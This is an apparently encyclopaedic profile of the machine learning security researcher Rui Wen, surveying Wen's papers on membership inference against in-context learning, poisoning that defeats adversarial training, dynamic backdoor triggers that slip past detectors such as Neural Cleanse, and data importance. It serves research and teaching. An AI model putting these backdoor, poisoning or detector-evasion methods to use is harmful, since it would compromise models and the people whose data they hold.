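# Rui Wen: career and research in machine learning security

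## Education, posts and collaborators

Rui Wen is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning, particularly how a trained model can reveal its training data and how someone who tampers with that data can steer the model. Wen is an assistant professor in the School of Computing at the Institute of Science Tokyo, according to the institute's staff database (*WEN RUI*, 9 October 2025) and KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants (*Wen Rui*, fiscal 2026). By September 2025 Wen had joined the group of Jun Sakuma, a professor at the institute who also leads a team on AI security and privacy at the research institute RIKEN. KAKEN lists one project with Wen as principal investigator, an early-career grant for fiscal 2026 to 2028 to study the vulnerability of single training examples, some of which may be much easier to attack than others.

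Four terms recur in this work, and all of them can be illustrated by a clinic that uses a model to sort patients' messages by department. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the data that developers trained a model on or showed it. An outsider who can tell that a person's message was in the clinic's training data learns that the person was a patient there. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model performs badly or misbehaves. For example, someone might send the clinic doctored messages, hoping they end up in the next training set. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The clinic's model might work normally until a message contains a certain phrase, and then mark that message as urgent. In-context learning means adapting a language model to a task by putting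 worked examples, called demonstrations, in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The clinic would paste a few correctly sorted messages above each new one. Those messages are also patient data, so membership inference can target them.

### From physics to encrypted search

Wen studied physics and worked on cryptography before moving into machine learning security. Wen's homepage, which has news up to June 2025, lists a 2019 bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Science and Technology of China, a summer internship at the University of Tokyo under Tsuyoshi Takagi, and then a final-year thesis at Shanghai Jiao Tong University under Yu Yu. The internship was on the security of cryptosystems based on "learning with errors", a problem from lattice-based cryptography. The attacker has to recover a secret s from many equations of the form b =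 ⟨a, s⟩ + e (mod q), where a and b are public and e is a small random error. Without the errors, ordinary elimination would find s quickly.

Part of the work for Wen's first publication, *LEAF* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2020), dates from the thesis year in Shanghai. *LEAF* lets a client find a record among encrypted records on a cloud server without revealing either the records or the query. Fully homomorphic encryption makes this possible because it lets the server add and multiply encrypted values without decrypting them. The server first compares the encrypted query with every record, which produces an encrypted row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each match. It then has to locate the first 1 without being able to read the row. Multiplications account for most of the computation in this second step. The obvious method needs on the order of n² multiplications for n records, and the best earlier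 protocol, by Adi Akavia, Craig Gentry and colleagues, needed on the order of n log n. *LEAF* needs a number proportional to n.

The saving comes from cutting the row into √n blocks of √n entries each. For each block, the server computes whether a 1 has appeared by the end of it. The first match is in the first block where the answer is 1. The answers are encrypted, so the server cannot go straight to that block. Instead, it multiplies the whole row by an encrypted mask that is 1 inside that block and 0 elsewhere, then adds the blocks together position by position. This leaves one short row, because the other blocks contribute only zeros, and the server runs the older protocol on it. With sixteen records and a first match at record 6, the two steps give the second block and an offset of 2 within it, and 4 + 2 = 6.

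Each test of whether a 1 has appeared yet takes about log(n/ε) multiplications, where ε is the error probability the client will accept. The older protocol runs the test n times. LEAF runs it about 2√n times and adds 2n multiplications for the masking. For 10,000 records and the ε of 2⁻⁸⁰ that Wen and colleagues chose, the older search needs roughly 930,000 multiplications and LEAF fewer than 40,000. However, LEAF chains about twice as many multiplications one after another, and homomorphic encryption slows down as the chain grows, so each multiplication took about 4.17 times as long in the tests. Even so, LEAF's search was faster from about 80 records upwards, and the whole protocol, including the matching step, was faster from 400. The tests stopped at 10,000 records, which is small for a cloud database, and the protocol as described returns only the first match.

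By the time *LEAF* appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in November 2020, Wen was affiliated with the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. The paper's last author, Yang Zhang, was also at CISPA. None of Wen's later papers is about encryption.

### The doctorate at CISPA

On an older homepage from the doctoral years, Wen lists Michael Backes as supervisor, Zhang as adviser, and poisoning and inference attacks as the main interests. Zhang, a tenured faculty member at CISPA, lists trustworthy machine learning first among the group's research areas, so Wen's change of subject followed the move to CISPA. Wen joined the programme committee of CCS 2024 while still a doctoral student.

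Wen defended the dissertation, dated 2024 on its title page, at Saarland University on 26 March 2025. In *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wen (2024) examines the vulnerabilities created by machine learning's dependence on data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. An attacker can extract information about the data from a model or feed bad data into it. The last part of the dissertation examines whether the examples that matter most to a model are also the ones most at risk.

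Four conference papers make up the body of the work:

- *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (CCS 2024) shows that an attacker can often identify demonstrations in a prompt, even with restricted access to the model.
- *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (ICLR 2023) presents a poisoning method that weakens adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on deliberately perturbed inputs so that small perturbations affect it less.
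- *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Euro S&P 2022) replaces the fixed trigger of earlier backdoors with triggers that vary.
- *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (NDSS 2025) links the success of several attacks to data importance, which is how much one training example contributes to a model's accuracy.

The dissertation begins with a statement of who did what. Zhang proposed the attack on in-context learning, a first version of one of its methods, and the general idea of the data-importance study. The idea of poisoning adversarial training came from Zhengyu Zhao. The backdoor paper grew out of a discussion between Ahmed Salem, Wen and Zhang. Salem designed and implemented the algorithm, while Wen handled the evaluation and the work on defences. For the other three papers, Wen was responsible for implementation and evaluation. Wen also extended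 the original ideas with a more advanced membership inference attack that works under tighter restrictions, a stronger poisoning attack than first planned, and new attacks and defences that use data importance.

So the starting idea usually came from someone else, and Wen's part was to strengthen the attack and measure how well it worked. That division of labour is common in a doctorate within a large group, but it makes the dissertation better evidence of Wen's skill in building and measuring attacks than of a research agenda Wen set alone. The statement is Wen's own account, but several of the people it describes were in a position to correct it. The four examiners who reported on the dissertation were Backes, Zhang, Tianhao Wang and Matthew Jagielski. Backes and Zhang co-wrote all four papers, and Wang co-wrote the one on poisoning. Jagielski worked on none of them, though Wen credits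 Jagielski's research with prompting an interest in how data and attacks interact.

### Collaborators and publications

Salem did more to shape Wen's early work than any co-author except the two supervisors. Salem and Wen are equal first authors of the backdoor paper, according to Wen's *publications*. They also worked together on *ML-Doctor* (2022), a common test bench for attacks that extract information from models, for which Wen shares first authorship with Yugeng Liu. *Last One Standing* (2023), which they wrote with Wang and others, compares three ways to adapt a language model. A fourth joint paper reports on a 2024 competition in attacking and defending language models, in which Wen's team came second.

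Wen has left CISPA but continued to collaborate with Yixin Wu, a doctoral student there. Their work together began with a 2021 preprint on graph neural networks, which learn from networks such as friendships between users. The preprint examines whether an attacker can tell that a given member of the network was in the training data. Wu then led a paper on the privacy of visual prompts, small learned patterns that adapt an image model to a new task. Wu lists two more joint papers for 2026, one on an AI agent that carries out inference attacks by itself and one on a method for identifying the safety filter in front of a chatbot.

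Wen has also had a smaller part in papers with other members of the CISPA group. Minxing Zhang led one on membership inference against models that generate images. Yiyong Liu led one on model stealing, which means training a copy of a model from its answers to queries, when the attacker has none of the original training data. Yukun Jiang led a study on a less related subject, the live comments that viewers post during esports broadcasts.

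Zheng Li co-authored papers with Wen both during and after Wen's doctorate. Li was the second author of the paper on in-context learning, moved to Shandong University as a full professor in January 2025, according to Zhang, and is the last author of Wen's newest first-author paper. That paper, *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), examines whether language models that developers have compressed to save money can still produce the answers that they pick out correctly in multiple-choice tests. Unusually for Wen's work, it does not involve attackers. Two of the co-authors, Lu Sun and Jiayang Liu, have the same names as postdoctoral researchers who were in Sakuma's group in September 2025, but the paper lists their affiliations as Tohoku University and Nanyang Technological University.

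A paper with Sakuma as last author is more directly connected to the move to Tokyo. Ragib Amin Nihal, a doctoral researcher in the group, led the work, with Wen as second author and Kazuhiro Nakadai as third. The paper is about conversations that get a language model to break its safety rules over several turns. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists it on the author page *Rui Wen* with the other three papers from 2026.

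The table sorts the whole record by year and type of venue.

| Year | Security conferences | Other conferences | Preprint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CCS: encrypted search | | |
| 2021 | | | Graph neural networks |
| 2022 | USENIX Security: *ML-Doctor*; Euro S&P: dynamic backdoors | | |
| 2023 | | ICLR: poisoning and adversarial training | *Last One Standing* |
| 2024 | CCS: in-context learning; USENIX Security: visual prompts, backdoors in customised language models | NeurIPS: competition report; WACV: generative models; ICWSM: esports comments | Data-free model stealing |
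| 2025 | NDSS: data importance; USENIX Security: reconstruction of training data | | |
| 2026 | | ACL Findings: attack agent, safety filters, multi-turn conversations; EMNLP: compressed models | |

Wen is first or joint first author of at least eight of the nineteen papers. Up to 2025, half of the papers appeared at the main security conferences. All four papers from 2026 appeared at language processing conferences, where Wen had not published before, and three of them were in *Findings*, the companion volume to the main programme of the ACL conference.

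The automatically compiled CSAuthors entry *Rui Wen* lists at least 17 papers between 2020 and 2025, but it counts the work on customised language models twice, once under the title of an early preprint and once under that of the published paper. Both this entry and the 19 June 2024 version of Wen's entry in the dblp bibliography, *Rui Wen 0002*, still place Wen at CISPA. The number distinguishes Wen from at least four other researchers of the same name who have their own dblp entries, including one at the technology company Tencent and one at an oceanography institute.

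Searching for Wen's papers or citations by name alone will return a mixture of work by different people. A second CSAuthors page, also titled *Rui Wen*, lists the paper with Nihal and Sakuma alongside other people's work on satellite images, weld seams and maize plants. The easiest person to confuse with Wen is a theoretical physicist. According to the profile *Rui Wen* on INSPIRE, a high-energy physics database, the physicist was an undergraduate from 2016 to 2020 at the university in Hefei where Wen took a physics degree in 2019, and then went to the University of British Columbia for a doctorate. The machine learning security researcher's ORCID identifier is 0009-0009-0691-7569.

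## Controlled experiments on leaking and poisoned data

In three of the four papers in Wen's dissertation, the researchers build a system, decide what an attacker can see and change, then attack it and count how often they succeed. Because they built the system, they know the right answer in every trial. The results apply only to attackers with the powers the researchers chose, so those powers matter as much as the success rates.

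### Detecting a record in a hidden prompt

A company that uses in-context learning may put the same prompt in front of every customer's query. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether a customer who never sees that prompt can tell if a particular record is in it. Earlier attacks needed the model's output probabilities, so a service can block them by returning only text. The new attacks use only text, but the attacker must already have the record and know its correct answer. In the clinic example, the attacker has the patient's message and knows which department it belongs to, but doesn't know whether the clinic put it in the prompt.

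Each of the four attacks uses a different signal to judge whether a record is a member. The baseline, GAP, counts a record as a member if the model answers it correctly, which works badly on strong models because they answer most records correctly anyway. In Inquiry, the attacker asks the model whether the record has come up before. In Repeat, the attacker supplies the start of the record and measures how close the model's continuation is in meaning to the real one.

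The fourth attack, Brainwash, is for services that allow only a fixed list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative", so the model can neither say that it has seen a record nor continue its text. The attacker repeatedly presents the record with a wrong answer and counts the repetitions needed before the model gives that answer too. Records in the prompt tend to need more repetitions. The attacker cannot see the model's confidence in the correct answer, and uses the count to estimate it.

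The researchers tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA, Vicuna and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on three sorting tasks: news stories by topic (the AGNews dataset), questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), and encyclopaedia-style entries by subject (DBPedia). They ran each experiment 500 times. Each time they built a prompt and had the attack judge two records, one from the prompt and one from outside it. Random guessing would be right half the time, so they report the advantage:

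Adv = 2 × (Acc − 0.5)

Acc is the share of correct judgements. An attack that is right 80% of the time has an advantage of 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60%.

The even split makes the scores easy to compare, but in a real attack, members would rarely make up half the candidates. If only one of 1,000 candidate records were in the prompt, an attack that was right 80% of the time on both members and non-members would wrongly flag about 200 records and might still miss the one in the prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore also checked how many members Repeat and Brainwash find when false alarms must be rare, and both still performed well.

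With one demonstration in the prompt, Brainwash had an advantage of over 95% against LLaMA on both AGNews and DBPedia. The simpler attacks were erratic: Inquiry reached 75% against LLaMA on AGNews, but Inquiry and GAP were both close to guessing against GPT-3.5. Repeat and Brainwash were weaker on GPT-3.5 but still worked, with an advantage of over 60% on TREC. The researchers also trained a small neural network to combine the signals from Repeat and Brainwash, which needed only 100 sample records. In one test, the two attacks had advantages of 73.0% and 67.8% separately and 81.2% together.

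Both of the stronger attacks weakened as the number of demonstrations in the prompt rose from one to six. Their success fell faster for the first demonstration than for the last, which is closest to the query. Demonstrations in the middle of the prompt were sometimes the hardest to detect. Against GPT-3.5, the advantage was 27.6% for the first of six demonstrations and 21.6% for the third. Each figure is based on 1,000 judgements, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points, so the gap could be chance, but LLaMA showed a similar dip.

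Longer prompts may not protect newer models as well. On the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, Brainwash still had an advantage of 58.2% on the last of sixteen demonstrations and 45.6% on the first. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at using long prompts, which would also make it leak more. Resistance did not improve steadily across the four versions that OpenAI released from March 2023, and no version was the most resistant to all four attacks. Brainwash and Inquiry became less effective and then recovered on the last version, while Repeat worked better on the recent versions than on the oldest.

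The researchers then tried three defences:

- **An instruction not to reveal the examples.** This weakened Inquiry on TREC but not on the other datasets, and Repeat sometimes did better with the instruction than without it.
- **A second model that rewords each output.** This weakened Repeat on every dataset. It cannot help against Brainwash, because rewording a one-word label either changes nothing or makes the answer wrong.
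- **Synthetic demonstrations made with differential privacy**, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect a result. Repeat fell almost to guessing, but Brainwash kept an advantage of 0.228.

Using all three cut the combined attack's advantage from 0.59 to 0.11, so its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 55.5%. But the synthetic demonstrations were close to gibberish, which can't teach a model much about a task. An operator would want to know how well the service still worked before adopting this defence.

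Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for the leak and leave open why different families of models are vulnerable to different attacks. They also found that it can be harder to tell whether a record was in the prompt when the model is already familiar with that kind of data. After they trained LLaMA on 2,000 DBPedia records, the attack's accuracy fell from 0.934 to 0.782, because the model had become more confident about DBPedia records in general, whether or not they were in the prompt. All the models they tested are now old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the newest version of GPT-3.5 in the study dates from January 2024. The experiments are good evidence that prompts can leak in this way, but the percentages are a poor guide to any service running in late 2026.

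### When the service looks up its examples

The assumption of a fixed prompt also leaves out many services. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies services that search a database for the examples most similar to each query and put those in the prompt. This helps the attacker because, if the target record is in the database, sending it as a query will probably pull it into the prompt, and a paraphrase will often do the same.

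They tested Repeat and Brainwash as baselines for their two new attacks. They credit both baselines to an earlier paper by Haonan Duan and colleagues in their main text, but to Wen's paper in their appendix. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the exact text of news articles, Repeat scored 0.979 against a small model called Pythia-1.4B, better than either new attack. With paraphrased text, it scored 0.552. One of the new attacks, which uses a second model on the attacker's own computer to estimate probabilities the service doesn't reveal, scored between 0.84 and 0.90 on the same paraphrased articles.

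Against a larger model, Gemma-7B, neither Repeat nor Brainwash scored above 0.58 on paraphrased text. Wen's two best attacks therefore depend heavily on having the record word for word, although information can leak without an exact copy. Kulkarni and colleagues add that ordinary usage limits could stop both attacks, since Repeat needs a long output and Brainwash needs an input that grows with each repetition.

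The follow-up also describes a more practical defence than gibberish demonstrations. The service answers the query several times with different retrieved examples, collects the most frequent words from those answers and asks the model for a final answer based on them. The target record then affects only one of the intermediate answers. On one dataset, this cut the AUC of the second new attack from 0.873 to between 0.52 and 0.57. The tests used one example per prompt and models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

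### Poisoning despite adversarial training

The poisoning experiments use images. Developers often collect images from the web, where other people control the content. In indiscriminate data poisoning, the attacker changes images too slightly for anyone to notice, leaves the labels unchanged, and tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. People who don't want others to train on their pictures can use the same technique to protect them.

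Adversarial training seemed a reliable defence. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that would cause the largest error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. The search can move each pixel value by at most ε_adv. A similar limit, ε_poi, applies to the poisoner's earlier changes. If ε_adv is at least as large as ε_poi, the developer's range includes the change that exactly undoes the poison. The worst error in that range is therefore at least as large as the error on the clean image, so reducing the worst error to a low level also ensures a low error on clean images. Tao and colleagues had proved a general version of this result.

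Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, found a way round the proof. The proof guarantees low error on clean images only if the developer can get the worst-case error down. Their method makes different classes hard to tell apart, whereas earlier poisons added shortcuts, which are patterns that match the labels and are easier to learn than the real content of the image. The poisoner shifts a cat picture's features, the numbers a trained model uses to represent the image internally, away from those of the average cat or towards those of the nearest other class. A person still sees a correctly labelled cat. But because the features of different classes are mixed together, the worst-case error stays high during training, and the proof then guarantees little about the error on clean images.

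The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let both the attacker and the defender change each pixel value by up to 8 on a 255-point scale. In the dissertation, Wen reports that poisoning cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained model from 84.88% to 71.57%. Discarding 83% of the training images would have lowered accuracy about as much. Seven other kinds of poison left accuracy between 83% and 87%. On two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the new method lowered accuracy by 12.2 and 10.6 percentage points.

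Wen also tried a more familiar poison, which maximises a model's error, and built it using an adversarially trained model. It cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by 12.02 points, only 1.3 fewer than the new feature-shifting method. The gap between the two was about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on TinyImageNet. Wen's explanation is that the familiar poison also entangles features to some extent. That fits the theory, but it means that a simpler attack, which other researchers had overlooked, could do much of the damage on CIFAR-10.

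A developer who suspects poisoning might try a different budget. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images when the poisoner's budget is 8. The last column is for a hybrid poison, which the researchers optimised against ordinary and adversarially trained models at the same time.

| Developer's budget | Clean training data | Entangled features | Hybrid poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.59% | – | about 12% |
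| 4 | 90.31% | 75.39% | 76.55% |
| 8 | 84.88% | 71.57% | 74.30% |
| 16 | 73.78% | 63.73% | 65.75% |

Raising the developer's budget to twice the poisoner's doesn't restore the model's accuracy, partly because stronger adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data. Lowering the budget helps a little. Poisons built to defeat adversarial training are weaker against ordinary models, so the hybrid is designed to work against ordinary training too. Of the four budgets, the developer's best choice against the hybrid is 4, which gives 76.55% accuracy, 18 points less than the best result with clean data.

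Knowing about the attack did not help the developer much either. Removing images whose features overlapped with another class raised accuracy from 71.57% to only 72.43%. Reversing the poisoner's method raised it to 75.32%, but required a clean, adversarially trained model, which a developer in this position would not normally have.

The poisoner also needs a lot of access. In the main tests, the poisoner could see and alter the whole training set, which is realistic for someone who publishes a dataset but not for someone who posts a few pictures. When the poisoner altered only a fifth of the images, accuracy was 81.41%, compared with 83.66% if the developer had discarded them. Still, the result undermined the rule that a matching budget is enough. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) presents the method as a challenge to that consensus.

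### Backdoors with changing triggers

Early backdoors in image classifiers used a small patch in a fixed position as the trigger, so defenders could search for it. A detector called Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that would make the model assign any image to a given class, does this for every class, and checks whether any patch is unusually small. A defender who finds a single image with the trigger can also copy the patch and retrain the model to ignore it.

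In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), Salem, Wen and colleagues varied both the pattern and the position of the patch, so that there was no single trigger to reconstruct. The simplest of their three methods uses random patches. The second uses a neural network to generate them. The third also gives that network the attacker's chosen class as an input, so that patches for different classes can appear in the same places. With all three methods, nearly 100% of triggered images were classified as the chosen class in tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces. Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images was about 92%, compared with 92.4% for a clean model.

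They then tested the backdoors against five defences.

| Defence | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | How the model's internal units respond to stimulation | Detected none of the backdoors |
| Neural Cleanse | The smallest patch that leads to each class | Rated every model clean |
| MNTD | The model's answers to a set of test queries | Detected most backdoors until the attacker trained against it |
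| STRIP | Whether the predicted class stays the same when other images are blended in | Failed for some target classes |
| Februus | The most influential area of the image, which it removes and repaints | Attack still worked 72% to 82% of the time |

The abstract overstates the results against MNTD by listing all five defences as bypassed. MNTD uses classifiers trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The researchers trained 50 of them, and at the default setting 98% detected the random patches, 74% the second method and 98% the third. The varying triggers produced much lower suspicion scores than a fixed trigger, but not low enough to avoid detection. Salem and colleagues then trained a backdoored model to fool a detector of the same kind, and only one of the 50 classifiers detected it. They tested this only with the third method, and it requires an attacker who controls the training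 and knows which defence to expect.

The evidence from Februus is more convincing because it includes a direct comparison. The defence cut the success rate of a fixed trigger to 0.25%, while varying triggers still worked most of the time. The results for ABS and Neural Cleanse are harder to interpret because the researchers both varied the triggers and planted a backdoor for every class. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that stands out, and perhaps none does when every class has a backdoor. Salem and colleagues name both changes as likely reasons for the failure but did not test them separately.

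The "dynamic" triggers also moved only among preset positions, usually four and at most sixteen. When the researchers allowed any position, the backdoor worked much less well and the model's normal accuracy fell sharply. With the handwritten digits, however, an attacker could succeed without controlling the training, by altering about 10% of the training data.

The researchers proposed their own defence, which passes each image through a network that compresses and rebuilds it, in the hope of removing the patch. This stopped the attack on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by only 25% on triggered images and by 4.8% on clean ones. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and the largest in the study are 64. The experiments therefore do not show how the triggers and defences would perform on full-size photographs. They also do not cover language models, where Wen later worked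 on a different kind of backdoor.

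## Comparative studies of attacks, data and benchmarks

Attack success rates from separate experiments are hard to compare because each team chooses its own models, data and attacker. In several studies, Wen and co-authors kept most of the setup the same and changed one thing at a time: the attack, the method of adapting the model, the training examples or the measure of success.

### Attacks and adaptation methods

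In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) ran four kinds of attack on the same 20 image classifiers, which they made by training five architectures on four datasets. The attacks were membership inference, model stealing, model inversion and attribute inference. Model inversion tries to recreate training images, and attribute inference tries to extract something the model was not built to predict, such as the race of a person whose age it estimates.

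The study, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2022, found that models more exposed to membership inference were harder to steal, with a correlation of −0.821. The likely reason is overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. An overfitted model is noticeably more confident about its training data, which helps membership inference, but a thief who doesn't have that data can't easily copy what the model memorised from it. The 20 models share only four datasets, so differences between the datasets could account for much of the correlation. Better evidence comes from following models through training, where membership inference became easier and stealing became harder over the first 100 passes through the data.

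Defences worked better against some of the four attacks than others. Training with differential privacy cut the accuracy of membership inference on celebrity faces from 72.1% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. But stolen copies of the protected model agreed with it on 90.3% of test images, up from 80.3% without the defence. Liu and colleagues say this defence does no significant damage to the models in general, but on one dataset it lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 34.7%.

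Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Last One Standing*, made a similar comparison of three ways to adapt a language model:

- **In-context learning** changes only the prompt.
- **Soft prompt tuning** also leaves the model's weights alone, but places a few trained vectors (ten in this study) in front of each input.
- **LoRA**, or low-rank adaptation, adds a trained correction to the model's weight matrices. It stores each correction as the product of two narrow matrices. A full correction to a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix would take 2.56 million numbers, while two matrices of width 16 take 51,200.

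The researchers varied the amount of data until the three methods performed about equally well. On DBPedia, that took four demonstrations for in-context learning, 300 training examples for LoRA and 800 for soft prompts.

In-context learning was the most vulnerable to membership inference. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the attack on GPT2-XL found 52% of the demonstrations, but only about 1% of the training examples for LoRA and soft prompts, about the same as guessing. LoRA and soft prompts were more vulnerable to backdoor attacks, which worked more often as the share of poisoned examples rose. With in-context learning, the backdoor attack's success rate stayed close to that of guessing even when three of the four demonstrations were poisoned. All three methods were vulnerable to model stealing, and 1,000 queries were enough to train a copy that agreed with the original more than 80% of the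 time.

The privacy result reflects the number of examples as well as the method. In-context learning leaked less with eight demonstrations than with four, so the study doesn't show that a prompt leaks more than LoRA would with equally little data. The resistance to backdoors is also limited. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues had found that a backdoor planted in the model itself still works after someone adapts the model with clean demonstrations.

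### Which training examples are most at risk

Records used to train the same model can also differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. In *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024) tested whether the records that contribute most to a model's accuracy are at greater risk. Wen's current grant project continues this work.

The simplest measure of data importance is leave-one-out. Train a model on the full dataset D, train another without example z, and compare their accuracy U on separate validation data:

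v(z) = U(D) − U(D∖{z})

Leave-one-out goes wrong when examples overlap. Suppose the clinic has three training messages and its model starts at 50% accuracy. Messages A and B are nearly identical, so adding either one raises accuracy by 20 points, but adding the other as well has no further effect. Message C always adds 10 points, so training on all three gives 80%. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the accuracy. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 10, although removing both A and B would lower accuracy by 20 points.

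The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors, avoids this. It averages what z adds to every possible subset S of the other examples:

v(z) = (1/N) × Σ [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

N is the number of examples, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. Dividing by C(N − 1, |S|) gives every subset size equal weight. Message A adds 20 points to the empty set, 0 to B alone, 20 to C alone and 0 to B and C together. The two single-message subsets count half each, so A's value is (20 + 0/2 + 20/2 + 0)/3 = 10 points. B and C also get 10 each, for a total of 30 points, which is what the three messages contribute together.

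Importance values are usually much smaller in larger datasets. In an illustration by Wen and colleagues, a valuable example adds 2 percentage points of accuracy, giving it an importance of 0.02, and a less valuable one adds 0.1 points, giving it 0.001. A negative value means that the example lowers accuracy, perhaps because it has the wrong label.

An exact calculation for N training images would require training on the order of 2^N models, which is impossible for the 50,000 in CIFAR10. Even leave-one-out would take more than 80 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The researchers therefore used KNN-Shapley, a method by Ruoxi Jia and colleagues that replaces the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier needs no training and labels an image based on the most similar training images, six in this study. The number of steps in the calculation grows only in proportion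 to N log N.

To check this shortcut, they trained separate models on the 5,000 highest-ranked and the 5,000 lowest-ranked examples. The accuracy gap was over 20%, compared with less than 7% when they ranked the examples by leave-one-out or by TRAK, a newer method. The shortcut therefore separates useful groups from less useful ones, though its score for any single image may be inaccurate for a neural network.

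Membership inference was much more successful on important examples. The researchers compared the 10,000 most important CIFAR10 images with the 10,000 least important. The attack identified 10.2 times as many of the important ones at a false alarm rate of 1%. On TinyImageNet the ratio was 27.9. Three other attacks also did better as importance rose, and the pattern held for two more image architectures and a dataset of shopping records.

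Part of this gap may arise because the attacks treat a confident prediction as a sign of membership. Important images tended to be easy for the model to learn, so it might have been confident about many of them even without seeing them in training. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for such differences by adding an importance term to the attack's score. This improved the attacks, but the researchers chose the term's weight by trying values until the results were best. A stricter test would compare models trained with and without each image.

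Deleting the most important records might not remove the risk. When the researchers removed the 10,000 most important CIFAR10 images and recalculated the scores, 99.14% of the next 10,000 had become more important. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already described a "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most vulnerable records exposes a new layer of vulnerable records.

Model stealing was also more efficient with important examples. The attacker uses them as queries, so the result concerns how useful they are to the attacker, not how exposed they are. With 1,000 queries, important images produced a copy of the CIFAR10 model with 53.77% accuracy, compared with 33.29% for unimportant ones. The original model's accuracy was 95.15%. Both sets of queries were spread fairly evenly over the ten classes, so class balance doesn't explain the gap.

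The result is not very surprising, because stealing a model is a form of training. In ordinary training on 2,000 CIFAR10 images, important examples also gave about 1.6 times the accuracy of unimportant ones. The advantage disappeared when the attacker queried the CIFAR10 model with important images from the celebrity faces or TinyImageNet. Importance depends on the task, so an attacker can't use one set of valuable queries against every model.

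Backdoor attacks needed fewer poisoned examples when those examples were important. With 50 poisoned CIFAR10 images, the attack worked 54.42% of the time for important images and 37.74% for unimportant ones. The gap narrowed with more poisoned images because the attack's success rate approached its maximum in both cases. Five other backdoor methods showed the same advantage. An attacker would not need the whole dataset to find important examples, because scores calculated from 2% of CIFAR10 had a correlation of 0.811 with the full scores.

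Attribute inference and reconstruction showed no consistent link with importance. For example, arched eyebrows were easier to infer for the more important faces, but high cheekbones were easier to infer only for unimportant ones. Reconstruction quality on CIFAR10 differed from the average by at most 13.02% with one attack and 5.35% with another.

These null results are less informative than the positive ones. For both tests, the researchers trained a separate model on each importance group, but their onion experiment shows that importance changes when the rest of the data is missing. They also judged reconstruction by a single score, FID, which Wen's next comparative study found unreliable on its own.

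### What counts as reconstructing a dataset

Data reconstruction means recovering a model's training data from the model. Researchers had defined it and measured success differently, so their results were hard to compare. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a common definition and tested ten attacks on images.

They first classify attacks by what the attacker has to work with. The training set may be fixed or may gain new data during training. The attacker may see the model's internal workings or only its outputs, and may have no similar data, loosely similar data or data from the same source. A reconstruction attack uses the model and this extra knowledge to produce a dataset of the same size as the target dataset. The attacker may generate more images and keep the best, but may not use the target data to choose them. Without these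 limits, an attacker could generate every possible image and claim to have recovered the training set.

The study uses three kinds of measure:

- **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the two datasets as wholes. A standard image network turns every image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the averages and spreads of those features are. Lower is better.
- **Sample distance** is the average difference between each reconstruction and the most similar training image.
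- **Coverage** is the share of training images that are the closest match for at least one reconstruction.

An attack that produced 100 good copies of one face from a set of 100 different faces would have a small sample distance but only 1% coverage. High coverage also means little by itself. One early attack reached 100% coverage on a set of 1,000 celebrity faces, but its images had a structural similarity of only 0.014 to the real ones, where 1 means identical.

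None of the ten attacks recovered a dataset exactly. On faces, the three best used a generative adversarial network, an image generator that the attacker trains on similar photographs. These attacks could therefore be inventing plausible faces rather than recovering training data. In one test, Wen and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of normal faces and faces with a black square in the corner. One of the generator-based attacks reproduced the square, so it must have taken some information from the model. However, a mark shared by many images is much easier to recover than one person's features.

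The benchmark's results also depended on the choice of measure. The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 faces and estimated how much each model had memorised. Memorisation here means how much more likely a model is to label an example correctly if it was trained on that example. They expected models that memorised more to leak more, but when measured by FID, these models often appeared to leak less.

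They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, which reconstruction was closest to the original. For each of 1,000 faces, GPT-4o chose among six reconstructions, one from each training size. The researchers repeated each comparison five times and took the most frequent choice. The table gives the results for PLGMI, one of the generator-based attacks.

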